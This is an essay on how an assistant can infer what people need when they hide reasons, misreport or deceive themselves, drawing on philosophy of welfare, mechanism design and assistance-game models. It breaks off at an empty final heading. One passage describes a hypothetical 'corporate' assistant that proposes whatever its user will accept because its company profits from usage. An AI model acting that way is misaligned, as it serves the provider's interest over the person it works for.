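# Inferring What People Need When They Hide It or Deceive Themselves

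## Principals, assistants and the kinds of false report

Anyone who acts for another person, whether a solicitor, a doctor or an AI system that drafts letters or books flights, has to find out what that person wants, mostly from what the person says and does. Theories of assistance in economics and computer science usually treat these words and choices as honest evidence of preferences, perhaps noisy but not biased. But people leave out what embarrasses them, give a respectable reason in place of the real one, and sometimes come to believe the respectable reason themselves. How much of a person's need can an assistant still work out when this happens, and what may it do with the answer?

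Suppose three people each ask an assistant to find them a job nearer home. Nadia's father is ill, and she wants to be able to reach him within minutes. She has told nobody at work, and she does not tell the assistant. Tom wants to get away from his manager, but he thinks applicants who complain about a manager look difficult, so he blames the commute. Ruth also blames the commute, and she believes it is the reason, but she is dreading the panel that will judge her for promotion. She drove the same road for six years without minding, and it began to bother her in the month her firm put her forward.

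Suppose the assistant finds each of them a transfer within their present firm to a branch ten minutes from home, under the same manager and with any promotion round going ahead as planned. This fully meets the request as each of them worded it. It may suit Nadia, if the branch lets her leave at short notice, but it is nearly worthless to Tom. Ruth would no longer have the drive but would still feel the dread, and she would probably find something wrong with the branch.

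### The vocabulary, and one trap in it

Nadia, Tom and Ruth are *principals*, people on whose behalf someone else acts. The *assistant* is the person or AI that acts for them. Lawyers use "principal" in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which sets out US common law, describes a relationship in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. AI developers have borrowed the word. Anthropic, for example, counts itself, the businesses that build on its model Claude and the end users as Claude's "principals".

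Economists often use "principal" the other way round. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information, the principal writes the rules. In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the principal offers a contract or game, which "agents" with private information about their own preferences then play. So the person in Nadia's position, who knows something the other side would like to know, is usually the agent in an economics paper. The legal sense is the right one for the three job seekers, because they hold the private information and the assistant works for them.

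A principal's *stated want* is what they ask for, here a job nearer home. The *interest* is their reason for asking, which the want may serve well (Nadia), badly, or not at all (Tom). The *true need* is what would in fact serve the person, which is not quite the same as either. Ruth's interest is to avoid the panel, but whether avoiding it or facing it would serve her depends on one's theory of need.

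A *utility function* ranks outcomes by assigning each a number for how much a person prefers it. Tom's might give 0 to staying where he is, 1 to the transfer, and 10 to a job just as far away under somebody else. A person's *type* is the private information, usually about preferences, that they have and the other side lacks. The three job seekers say they want the same thing but differ in type. Economists ordinarily assume that people can observe their own type, although Ruth has not observed hers. In the MIT notes, for example, each participant observes their own preference parameter and nobody else's.

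### Two questions about a false report

We can sort most of the ways a stated want can mislead an assistant by asking whether the person knows the truth and whether they have a motive to obscure it.

| | Motive to obscure the truth | No such motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the truth** | Reticence (Nadia), misreport (Tom) | Clumsy wording; requirements left unspoken but willingly shared |
| **Does not know the truth** | Self-deception (Ruth) | Plain ignorance; preferences not yet formed |

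Nadia's case is *reticence*: she knowingly leaves out something relevant to the assistant's task. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, uses the word differently, only for silence about things the speaker thinks irrelevant to the exchange, such as not telling a stranger on a plane what one earns. If the speaker believes the information is relevant and still withholds it, Mahon calls this keeping a secret, and by that definition Nadia is keeping one. Under either term, what matters is whether the information is relevant. An assistant looking for jobs does not need to know Nadia's views on religion, so her silence about them does not affect its work.

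Mahon also holds that silence meant to produce a false belief is attempted deception, not just secrecy. If Nadia keeps quiet so that the assistant will think she wants only convenience, she is attempting to deceive it. Her words would be the same if she were only keeping a secret, so an assistant that sees only the words cannot tell which she is doing.

Tom's case is *misreport*, a statement or action chosen to give a false picture of one's preferences. This is broader than lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Tom may well be tired of the drive, in which case "the commute is wearing me out" is true and he misleads without lying. He can also mislead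 without saying anything, as an unmarried person does by wearing a wedding ring in the encyclopedia's example. Tom could sort the vacancies by distance and click on the nearest ones, which would mislead an assistant that learns from clicks. The traditional definition also rules out lying to anything the speaker believes is not a person, and the encyclopedia includes robots among its examples. So if Tom regards an AI assistant as a machine, even a flat falsehood typed into it is not a lie, though it will still spoil the job search.

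Ruth's case is *self-deception*, meaning that she holds a false or unsupported belief about herself because she has a motive to hold it. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) attributes the self-deceiver's false belief to a motivational bias that pulls her away from a conclusion her own information supports, not merely to stupidity or missing information, as in ordinary error. In Van Leeuwen's example, a businesswoman takes out a loan for a failing firm because she believes that things are picking up. She acts on the belief at her own expense, which a liar would be unlikely to do.

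It is a little too simple to say that Ruth "does not know the truth". The minimal description in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) allows that self-deceivers may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth, and accounts of self-deception disagree about whether they believe it at some level. For an assistant, the cruder practical test is whether Ruth can give the real reason when it asks and she wants to help. She can't, because her motive has already shaped her belief, and her answer is sincere.

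### When nobody is hiding anything

Most misunderstandings an assistant encounters are presumably more innocent than these. They are easy to confuse with concealment because, in both cases, what the person asked for differs from what would help.

Somebody might say "nearer home" and mean the town where they grew up, which is clumsy wording that a single question clears up. Incomplete wording often comes from a wrong belief about the assistant. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead empties the current account at once and triggers overdraft fees. The customer knew what they wanted, but either thought the chatbot knew too or forgot to spell it out. Sikes and Sreedharan propose that the assistant should ask questions,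 and found that in some of their planning tasks this greatly improved a language model's guesses about the person's goals. But the "person" who answered was another language model, which had the full list of goals and instructions to answer questions about them, so the result is relevant to customers like this one but is little evidence about Tom.

People leave other requirements unspoken because they expect any sensible listener to fill them in. In *AURA* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions about a shared scene, someone asks "where is Lin Wei?" to find out whether she is free. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 tasks around requests of this sort. In one, the user asks for old documents to be deleted to free up space, but plainly does not mean active projects or files without a backup. The best of the 16 models they tested met every requirement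 in 48.3% of the tasks, though newer models have since replaced those, so the figure is a poor guide to present ability. One reason for failure was that models often acted without first checking a calendar or setting that held the information they needed, even though it was openly available and no one had arranged it to mislead them.

Plain ignorance looks the most like self-deception. A fourth job seeker might blame the commute for tiredness caused by anaemia. He would be as wrong as Ruth about why he wants to move, and just as sincere. But when a blood test showed the anaemia, he would accept the result and stop looking for jobs. Ruth would be more likely to explain away contrary evidence, like the mother in the encyclopedia's entry on self-deception who misreads the signs of her daughter's learning difficulties because she wants there to be none.

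Some preferences do not exist yet. A person who has never considered how much pay they would give up for an extra hour a day has no answer to conceal or get wrong, so the question of whether they know the truth does not apply. An assistant that presses them for a figure may partly create the preference it then records.

### How evidence should move an assistant's beliefs

An assistant that cannot see a principal's type can still attach probabilities to the possibilities and revise them as evidence comes in. The standard rule for this is Bayesian updating. With invented figures, suppose that of every 100 people who ask for a job nearer home, 60 really are moved by the commute, 15 have a family duty like Nadia's, 15 want to escape a manager and 10 dread a promotion panel. The assistant offers the transfer to the nearby branch, and the principal refuses it. Some kinds of people would refuse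 far more often than others:

| Real reason | Of 100 who ask | Would refuse the transfer | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commute | 60 | 6 | 20% |
| A family duty | 15 | 3 | 10% |
| The manager | 15 | 12 | 40% |
| The promotion panel | 10 | 9 | 30% |

Thirty people in the hundred refuse, and 12 of those 30 have a bad manager. So the refusal should raise the assistant's probability for "the manager" from 15% to 40%, while "the commute" drops from 60% to 20%. The probability before the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

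P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

which for the manager comes to 0.8 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.40.

Assumptions about honesty enter through P(E | H), the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose that at the start the assistant simply asks for the reason and hears "the commute". If its designer assumed that people with a bad manager always say so, the chance of this answer from someone like Tom is zero, and so is the posterior for his hypothesis. Because the rule multiplies, no number of refused transfers can then raise it above zero. If the designer assumed instead that everyone says "the commute" whatever their reason, the answer carries no information and Tom's hypothesis stays at 15%. A sensible assumption lies between these two, and choosing it requires knowing who has a motive to say what. People like Ruth complicate this, because all ten of them would say "the commute"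 and believe it, so even a perfect lie detector would pass them.

### Why the kind of falsehood matters

If a person knows the truth, changing what they stand to gain can change what they say. The economist Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, works through a sale in which the object is equally likely to be worth $0 or $80 to the seller, and equally likely to be worth $20 or $100 to the buyer. A mediator asks each side for its value and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. A seller who puts no value on the object expects to gain $30 by being honest and $45 by claiming that it is worth $80. Myerson then changes the terms so that when only one side reports being eager to trade (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), the sale goes through five times in six, at a price that leaves the eager side a gain of $20. This seller now expects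 $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth. Economists call such a procedure *incentive compatible* because no participant can do better by lying than by reporting truthfully. The drawback is that when only one side is eager, one mutually beneficial sale in six fails.

All of this assumes that the seller knows what the object is worth to him. If he were wrong about that, better terms would only lead him to report his mistaken value honestly. Some evidence suggests that people's answers show a similar division between deliberate misreporting and self-deception. Delroy Paulhus's *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984) compared undergraduates' scores, under anonymous and public conditions, on questionnaires designed to detect flattering self-descriptions. Scores on the scales that mainly measured impression management, the deliberate kind, rose most when the answers were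 public; scores on those that measured self-deception rose less. (Later tests have not always separated the conscious and unconscious kinds so clearly.) Nadia and Tom, then, might tell an assistant more if they had less to lose by being candid, and a perfectly loyal assistant may already remove much of their reason to hold back. Ruth would still answer "the commute" to the same assistant on the same terms. An incentive could help her only indirectly, by making the truth less frightening to notice. If her firm told her that she could put off the panel for a year without penalty, she might find that the drive had stopped bothering her.

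## What could make a need the true one

An assistant that knew Ruth was dreading the promotion panel would still need a standard for what serves a person before it could decide whether to help her avoid the panel or get through it. The main candidates are what she wants now, what she would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly, and what she needs whether or not she wants it.

### Present desire

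On the simplest view, something serves a person if and only if it satisfies a desire she has now, and the stronger the desire, the better it serves her. That desire may differ from what she says she wants. Only a change of manager would serve Tom, and only being able to reach her father quickly would serve Nadia. Ruth wants the shorter drive, and she also wants to escape the panel, though she does not admit this to herself. If the hidden desire is stronger, cancelling the panel would serve her better than any transfer.

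But people can want things because of false beliefs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would hardly help him. We could rescue the simple view by saying that Fred wants "the box with the diamond", since he is mistaken only about means. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives cases where this is harder to do. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and she wants him in particular rather than a compatible husband. In another, someone would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Pineapple would be good for this person, although none of their present desires would lead them to it.

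### What a better-informed self would want

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires against the facts. Roughly, a desire passes if it would survive, or arise from, repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant information. A stronger version identifies a person's good with whatever she would want if she knew everything about her options, but this can overlook her need for information. If she wants to see a film, she would do well to look up the screening times, yet her fully informed self would already know them and have no wish to look them up.

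Peter Railton's version, the subject of *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), avoids this by separating the adviser from the person advised. Start with an actual person, A. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own psychology, history and circumstances. Call the result A+. Then:

x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want x, were A+ in A's actual circumstances.

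Nadia+ might know that the firm already lets carers leave without notice, and would then want Nadia to apply for that and keep her present job. Tom+ might know that the manager is leaving next month. Ruth+ knows that Ruth dreads the panel, how it would go, and whether Ruth would like the new job. If the panel would go well and Ruth would like the job, Ruth+ would want her to go through with it, though she might first want Ruth to ask for a delay because Ruth is frightened. If Ruth would hate the job, Ruth+ would want her to turn down the promotion openly and stay where she is. So the definition shows which facts would settle Ruth's case, but doesn't settle it without them.

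In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that the informed self's advice is also limited by what it could reliably convey, because it cannot want the actual self to want something irrationally. Ruth+ may know, from having imagined the job in full, that Ruth would flourish in it. But if nothing anyone could tell or show Ruth would give her reason to believe this, then on Shemmer's argument Ruth+ cannot sensibly want her to want the job.

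Yudkowsky, who works on AI, proposed a collective version, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. It is roughly what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The proposal is more a procedure for getting an AI to find out what is good for people than a definition of their good, so an occasional wrong answer would not refute it as it would a definition.

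Yudkowsky also has a single-person example close to Ruth's situation. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He bases this on a value Fred already holds, not one that the person doing the extrapolating would like him to hold.

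### Needs that hold whatever one desires

A sick person needs medicine even if he has no desire for it. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) restates the philosopher David Wiggins's account of this kind of need in terms of possible futures. A person needs x if and only if she has x in every realistic future in which she escapes harm, and there is at least one such future. Realistic futures exclude those that are technically or economically out of reach or morally unacceptable. For example, someone needs money for shoes partly because stealing a pair does not count as an alternative.

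Colton points out that people also need things that only reduce danger, such as seatbelts. Most drivers without a seatbelt get home unharmed, so seatbelts fail a test that counts something as a need only if every harmless future includes it. Nadia's father may likewise get through the year without an emergency, and then she would come to no harm in her present job, so on Wiggins's formula she does not need to work nearby. Colton adds a probabilistic analysis, on which whether a person needs something depends on how it affects their *expected* quality of life, up to a threshold of life going well. By that test Nadia probably does need to be near her father, or at least needs somebody to be.

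According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished three kinds of need: things needed only to satisfy a desire one could give up, things needed to satisfy a desire one cannot get rid of (such as an addiction), and things needed whatever one desires. He thought that going without harms a person only in the last two cases, and that only these needs have special moral weight. Tom's wish for a new manager probably lacks that weight unless his current one is making him ill. Ruth's wish to escape the panel may have it if she cannot get rid of her dread, though her better-informed self might want her to face the panel.

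| | Present desire | Informed desire | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nadia** | To reach her father quickly | The same, by whatever arrangement works best | Cover for an emergency, if reducing danger counts |
| **Tom** | A different manager | The same, unless his is about to leave | None, unless the manager is harming him |
| **Ruth** | A shorter drive and no panel | Depends on how the panel and the job would turn out | Relief from the dread, if she cannot shake it off |

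Brian Barry objected that "she needs x" is always short for "she needs x in order to get y", so that only y matters. Wiggins replied that in the serious cases y is already part of the meaning, because the need just is a requirement for avoiding harm. A more practical objection comes from James Griffin, who imagined scholars choosing between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment would meet a need, for health, and the extension would satisfy only an informed desire. But the scholars would rather have the library, and it would be odd to insist on giving them the gym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common reply to worries of this sort, that the people whose needs are in question can take part in deciding what they are. That seems right, though it concedes that need alone does not settle what to give them. (Whether anyone may overrule the scholars is a separate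 question, about paternalism.)

### Why listen to an imaginary self?

Norlin (1995) reviews a paper in which Connie Rosati raises two objections to full-information theories. One concerns the ideal adviser's authority. If a woman freely points out her friends' failings, her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to understand fully how this feels to them. The woman may lack that ability, and so may not care what the adviser recommends. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

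Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are part of her motivation too. If Ruth already wishes she were braver, an adviser who wants her to face the panel is speaking for something she cares about. But if Ruth has never wished to be braver or more senior than she is, the objection stands.

Rosati also objects that the ideal adviser is not a possible person. Fully appreciating a life of close sympathy with others takes one kind of character, and fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness takes another. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character left with which to prefer one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. If one can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can spoil one's judgement of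 another, then the adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a life is not much like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. The adviser's opinions would also vary over time, with no obvious way to choose among them. An adviser used to perfection might even conclude that the limited person it advises would be better off dead.

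One reply is to replace the single adviser with many versions of the person who developed along different paths, and let them vote. This produces an answer when they disagree, but it doesn't explain why the winning answer would be the right one. Norlin's reply, which seems better to me, is that the objections apply only to theories that require a person to know *everything* about her options. Rosati might accept "fully informed" if it meant only knowing all that the person is capable of knowing. For most of what an assistant has to work out, the imagined person needs to know even less. For example, we can imagine Ruth having noticed that she dreads the panel without imagining that she has lived many different lives.

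David Enoch asked why a theory based on desire should correct desires. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be nothing to correct. In the same way, if desires make things good, improving them seems pointless. Sobel, this time defending idealisation, replied in 2009 that the aim of correcting desires is to let people respond to the option as it really is. A careful ice-cream tasting varies the order of flavours and has people clear their palates between them, but its organisers don't have to believe in a best flavour that exists independently of what the tasters like.

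I find this a convincing reason to correct mistakes about an option. It does not give any particular idealised self final authority, and *On the limits of idealized values* argues that none has it. People can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical versions of themselves, and must partly create themselves instead of forever trying to predict who they would become.

### Preferences that depend on the question

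Economists look behind people's actual choices with a method called *preference purification*. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, and use that as the measure of her welfare. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a version for a doctor whose patient is unconscious but once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits the answers to a model of how people really choose, including their tendency to weigh losses too heavily and to distort probabilities. The doctor then resets those two features to neutral values and acts on the preferences that remain.

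Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a true preference to find. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. It is hard to see why wording and ownership should matter this much, but that does not make $7.12 too high or $3.12 too low.

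Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. The SuperReasoner is an imagined version of Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and all the available information. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may still not determine which is better for him overall. If it does not, and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So Joe's choices can depend on the display even when there is no error to remove. Purification assumes they cannot, and in effect assumes an *inner rational agent* with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a fallible psychology.

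The argument still allows some choices to count as mistakes, and Infante and colleagues accept that buying identical electricity at a higher price is one. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't need the inner agent if we think of rationality as a structure that a person's attitudes should have, not as a process already going on inside her. That seems to answer the psychological objection. But if someone has two prices for the same mug, consistency requires her to revise at least one of them and doesn't determine which.

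The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people offered two bets often choose the one with a good chance of a modest prize, yet put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and construct it differently depending on the question. If Tom has never put a price on his travelling time, he might honestly give one figure for the pay he would give up to save an hour and a very different one for the extra pay he would want for travelling an hour longer.

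The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has applied a similar thought to *assistance games*, models in which a person and an assistant share the person's payoff but only the person knows what it is. These models assume that the person knows their own *reward function*, in effect their utility function. Armstrong imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when the AI checks. If people know their reward functions, the AI should then maximise money. Armstrong thinks people instead have a collection of partial models, each with clear preferences in familiar situations, and that somebody has to put these together before there is a complete reward function to maximise. An AI working from this view would keep asking questions, such as whether the person would still want the money if they could buy nothing with it and everyone despised them.

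A designer of assistance games could fairly reply that an AI would ask the same question if it merely allowed for the possibility that people answer carelessly. Armstrong adds that the person may have had no answer before being asked. In that case, the choice of examples, and even their order, can affect what the person ends up wanting, and better inference will not remove the effect.

### Wanting little because little was on offer

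A fourth person, Grace, has packed orders in the firm's warehouse for twenty years. The firm has never promoted anyone from the warehouse. She once wanted to be a supervisor, but gradually stopped wanting it, and now asks only for the same job nearer home. She isn't hiding anything, and her beliefs about the firm are accurate.

An *adaptive preference* is one that has adjusted to what is available without the person deciding that it should. Jon Elster's example was the fox who cannot reach the grapes and so comes to believe they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, which seems wrong when being kept from them is why he stopped wanting them. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might, is different because she chose the change.

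Adaptive preference and self-deception overlap, but they are not the same. The fox who believes the grapes are sour has a false belief and a motive for holding it, so he is at least close to self-deception. A fox who simply lost his appetite for grapes would have made no mistake. Grace is like this second fox. Ruth has a false belief, and the thing she is avoiding is open to her. I expect the two women would respond differently to an explanation. Grace could agree that she stopped wanting promotion because nobody offered it, and still not want it. Ruth could hardly accept that the panel is behind her request and go on blaming the drive. A real vacancy would also help tell the cases apart, since it might revive Grace's ambition over time, while a vacancy is what set off Ruth's trouble.

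Information alone may not change what Grace wants, which is a problem for informed-desire theories. Martha Nussbaum concludes that politics should not rest on existing preferences, and defends a list of things central to a decent life even where many women have learned not to want them. Some critics doubt that deprived people prefer their situations to better ones, rather than making the best of bad options. Serene Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preference but warns that a sensible response to hardship, or a different idea of a good life, can be mistaken for it. Khader starts by assuming that people generally want to flourish. Someone applying this approach to Grace would find out what hours supervisors work, and what else she does with her evenings, before deciding that the warehouse has stunted her.

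### Which disputes an assistant can leave open

Some of these arguments make no difference to the job search. The assistant has the same reason to let Grace try the supervisor's post for a day whether her informed desires make the post good for her or merely show that it is. Barry and Wiggins disagree about whether every need is for some further end, but either way the assistant has to find out what Nadia's transfer is for. It also doesn't matter here whether an all-knowing adviser is possible, because no one in the job search will consult one.

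How the assistant should handle inconsistent answers depends on whether Tom has a true value to find. If he has a fixed value for an hour's travel and reports it noisily, the assistant should ask several times and average his answers. If he has no fixed value, the assistant would do better to show him that his answers differ and let him settle on one, or to look for a job that suits him on either figure. Averaging would be a mistake in that case. The two mug prices, for example, average $5.12, but that is the midpoint of two framing effects, and nothing suggests that it is anybody's true price.

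The choice of standard matters when different standards lead to different actions and the assistant cannot do both. For Grace it often can do both, by arranging the transfer and mentioning that another firm promotes its packers. For Ruth it may have to choose between helping her withdraw from the panel and helping her prepare. Yudkowsky suggests that someone helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people judge such things badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. (He thinks an extremely powerful AI needs different precautions, but an assistant that arranges job transfers is much closer to the friend.) He also suggests that a conclusion should have less weight the harder it would be to explain to the person, and that this discount should be steeper for a recommendation to act than for a warning. On that basis,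 the assistant has a better case for asking Ruth to wait a week before she withdraws than for signing her up to face the panel.

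## Why an assistance game gives the principal no reason to lie

The main argument for expecting principals to be honest is that if an assistant wants only what is best for the principal, a false report just makes it worse at helping her. Similarly, a passenger who gives a taxi driver the wrong address mostly hurts herself. The argument is easier to examine if we set aside disputes about true needs and suppose that a utility function determines what is best for the principal, and that she knows what that function is.

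### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game between a human and a robot, here the principal and the assistant. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. It becomes cooperative when the person knows about the watcher and wants it to learn. Formally, the game is a list

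M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

in which H marks the human and R the robot.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Tom's job search |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | His present post, the vacancies, the applications under way |
| A_H, A_R | The actions open to each player | Tom can talk or click; the assistant can search or apply |
| T | The chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How likely an application is to succeed |
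| Θ | The possible preferences, of which θ is the actual one | Minding the drive, minding the manager |
| r | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | How good the resulting job is for Tom |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of states and preferences | How common each motive is among people who ask |
| γ | A discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1 | How much worse it is to wait |

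At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from P₀, which both players know, but only the principal sees θ. In each round, both players see the state and act, then receive the same reward r. A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing actions, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Because teaching and learning raise the shared reward, the principal has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this game, where problems come only from what the assistant doesn't know, with employment, where the employee has desires of their own.

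They also proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the assistant's *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ. In statistical terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic. Once the assistant has updated on a refused transfer, for example, it can forget the conversation and plan from the current state and the updated probabilities. This works because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. So a principal can affect what the assistant does next only by changing the world or the assistant's belief, and lying is an attempt to change the belief.

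### Why the honest message is best

Suppose the principal can simply report θ and the assistant believes her. Let u(a; θ) be what an action a is worth to her, and a\*(θ) the best action for someone with preferences θ. Then for any false report θ′,

u(a\*(θ); θ) ≥ u(a\*(θ′); θ)

because nothing the assistant can do is better for her than a\*(θ). With the utilities Tom had earlier, telling the truth gets him the distant job under somebody else, worth 10, and blaming the commute gets him the transfer, worth 1. The procedure is therefore incentive compatible, and it does not have to give up any good outcomes to become so, as Myerson's mediator had to give up one sale in six. Myerson's seller could profit from a lie because the mediator was also serving the buyer. (The inequality allows ties. A lie that leaves the assistant's choice unchanged costs nothing, so the argument removes the reason to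 lie without always giving a reason not to.)

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version of this for a *signalling game*, in which a player with private information sends a message and the other player acts on it. The principal's type is drawn at random, and she sends the assistant a set of comparisons between pairs of options. For each pair she can report that she prefers the first, prefers the second or cannot tell them apart, so n pairs allow 3ⁿ messages. The assistant uses the comparisons to estimate her utility function, ν, and picks a new option x to compare with the status quo o. It can then carry out x, do nothing, or hand the decision back to her. Both players receive ν(x) if x goes ahead and ν(o) if it does not. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one does not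 directly affect either player's payoff and the assistant cannot verify it.

According to their Proposition 4, the principal's best action is always to send the honest message, which reports each comparison as it is. In the proof, the message doesn't matter if the assistant hands the decision back to her. Otherwise the assistant takes whichever of x and o has the higher estimated utility, so a message that makes the worse option look better gets her the worse option.

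This rules out lies that turn a correct estimate into a wrong one. But an honest message can also produce a wrong estimate. Suppose the assistant asks Tom only whether he prefers a near branch or a far one, both under his present manager. He truthfully says the near one. The assistant concludes that he cares about distance and arranges the transfer, which is worth 1 to him. If he had falsely said he preferred the far branch, the assistant might have chosen the distant job under a new manager, which is worth 10. A better question would remove Tom's reason to lie, but he may not get to choose the question. So the proposition must also assume that an honest message tells the assistant enough to rank the options correctly.

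Benavoli and colleagues describe one case where the principal has a reason to lie. In their model, people choose noisily, so a principal may prefer x and still pick o when the decision comes back to her. They write that if she can foresee this, her best message is one that makes the assistant wrongly estimate that o is better, so that it agrees with the choice she is going to make. This is right only if the passing impulse counts as her preference. By the payoffs in their own model, x is still better for her, so she has a reason to overstate her preference for x instead. If Tom expects to lose his nerve when an offer arrives, he might exaggerate how much he wants to leave, hoping the assistant will accept the job without asking him again. Either way, the principal sends a false message to a loyal assistant because she does not trust her own later choice. Benavoli and colleagues expect this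 reason to lie to disappear when the same two players meet repeatedly, since no one can tailor a message to every future slip, but they leave the proof for later.

### Six premises

The argument can be laid out with everything it needs:

1. The assistant pursues only the principal's utility.
2. It has only one principal.
3. The principal knows her utility.
4. She cares only about outcomes, not about what anyone says or who learns it.
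5. The assistant reads her messages correctly.
6. Both sides know all of this.

The principal can give an accurate report (premise 3), and that report leaves the assistant with a true belief (premise 5). The assistant then does whatever is best for her (premises 1 and 2). Nothing else about the exchange matters to her (premise 4), so no other message could serve her better. She knows this (premise 6), so she can speak freely and the assistant can take her at her word.

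Without premise 1, a true belief no longer leads to the best action. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" assistant, which suggests whatever the principal is most likely to accept. They chose the name because a company that charges by use profits from frequent exchanges. If such an assistant knows Tom's utilities exactly and Tom chooses without error, it knows he will accept anything better than staying put, so it may offer him the transfer. Tom could then gain by claiming that he would rather stay than transfer. The assistant would believe that he would accept only the distant job, and he would get 10 instead of 1.

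The same step fails without premise 2. If the assistant also works for a colleague who wants the same vacancy, the best action overall may not be the best one for Tom, and he may gain by overstating his case.

Ruth's case shows what happens when premise 3 fails. Her report is honest but false, so an assistant that interprets it perfectly ends up with a false belief. She still has no reason to lie, but the assistant can no longer rely on her honesty to learn what she needs.

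Premise 4 fails in Nadia's case. Suppose the assistant could find her an arrangement worth 10 if she explained about her father, and that she will get the transfer, worth 7, if she keeps quiet. If having anyone know is a loss of 4 to her, telling the assistant leaves her with 6, so she does better to keep quiet. The assistant's loyalty does not help, because the loss comes from the telling itself and nothing the assistant does afterwards can undo it. Benavoli and colleagues do consider messages that carry a penalty, but their penalty depends on a message's length. That gives the principal a reason to say less, whereas Nadia's loss comes from revealing one particular fact, however briefly she states it. Such a loss can also give a principal a reason to lie, if silence would itself arouse suspicion.

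Premise 6 matters because a principal acts on what she believes about the assistant, and she may be wrong. Tom, for example, is afraid of looking difficult. Suppose the assistant would never hold a complaint about his manager against him, but he thinks there is a probability p that it would pass the complaint on, which would give him a payoff of −5. He then expects 10 − 15p from honesty and 1 from his cover story, so he should tell the truth unless p is above 60%. But if the cover story would get him a job worth 9, a suspicion of 7% would be enough to make him lie. So people have the least reason to tell an assistant the truth when a respectable excuse already gets them most of what they want.

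Both players in the game also start with the same beliefs about the world, and Benavoli and colleagues accept that the guarantees can fail when those beliefs differ. If Tom is sure a firm is sound but the assistant thinks it is about to close, Tom may be tempted to say he doesn't mind risk, even though he does.

Premise 5 is harder to assess, because reading a message correctly is not the same as taking it literally.

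### Paperclips and staples

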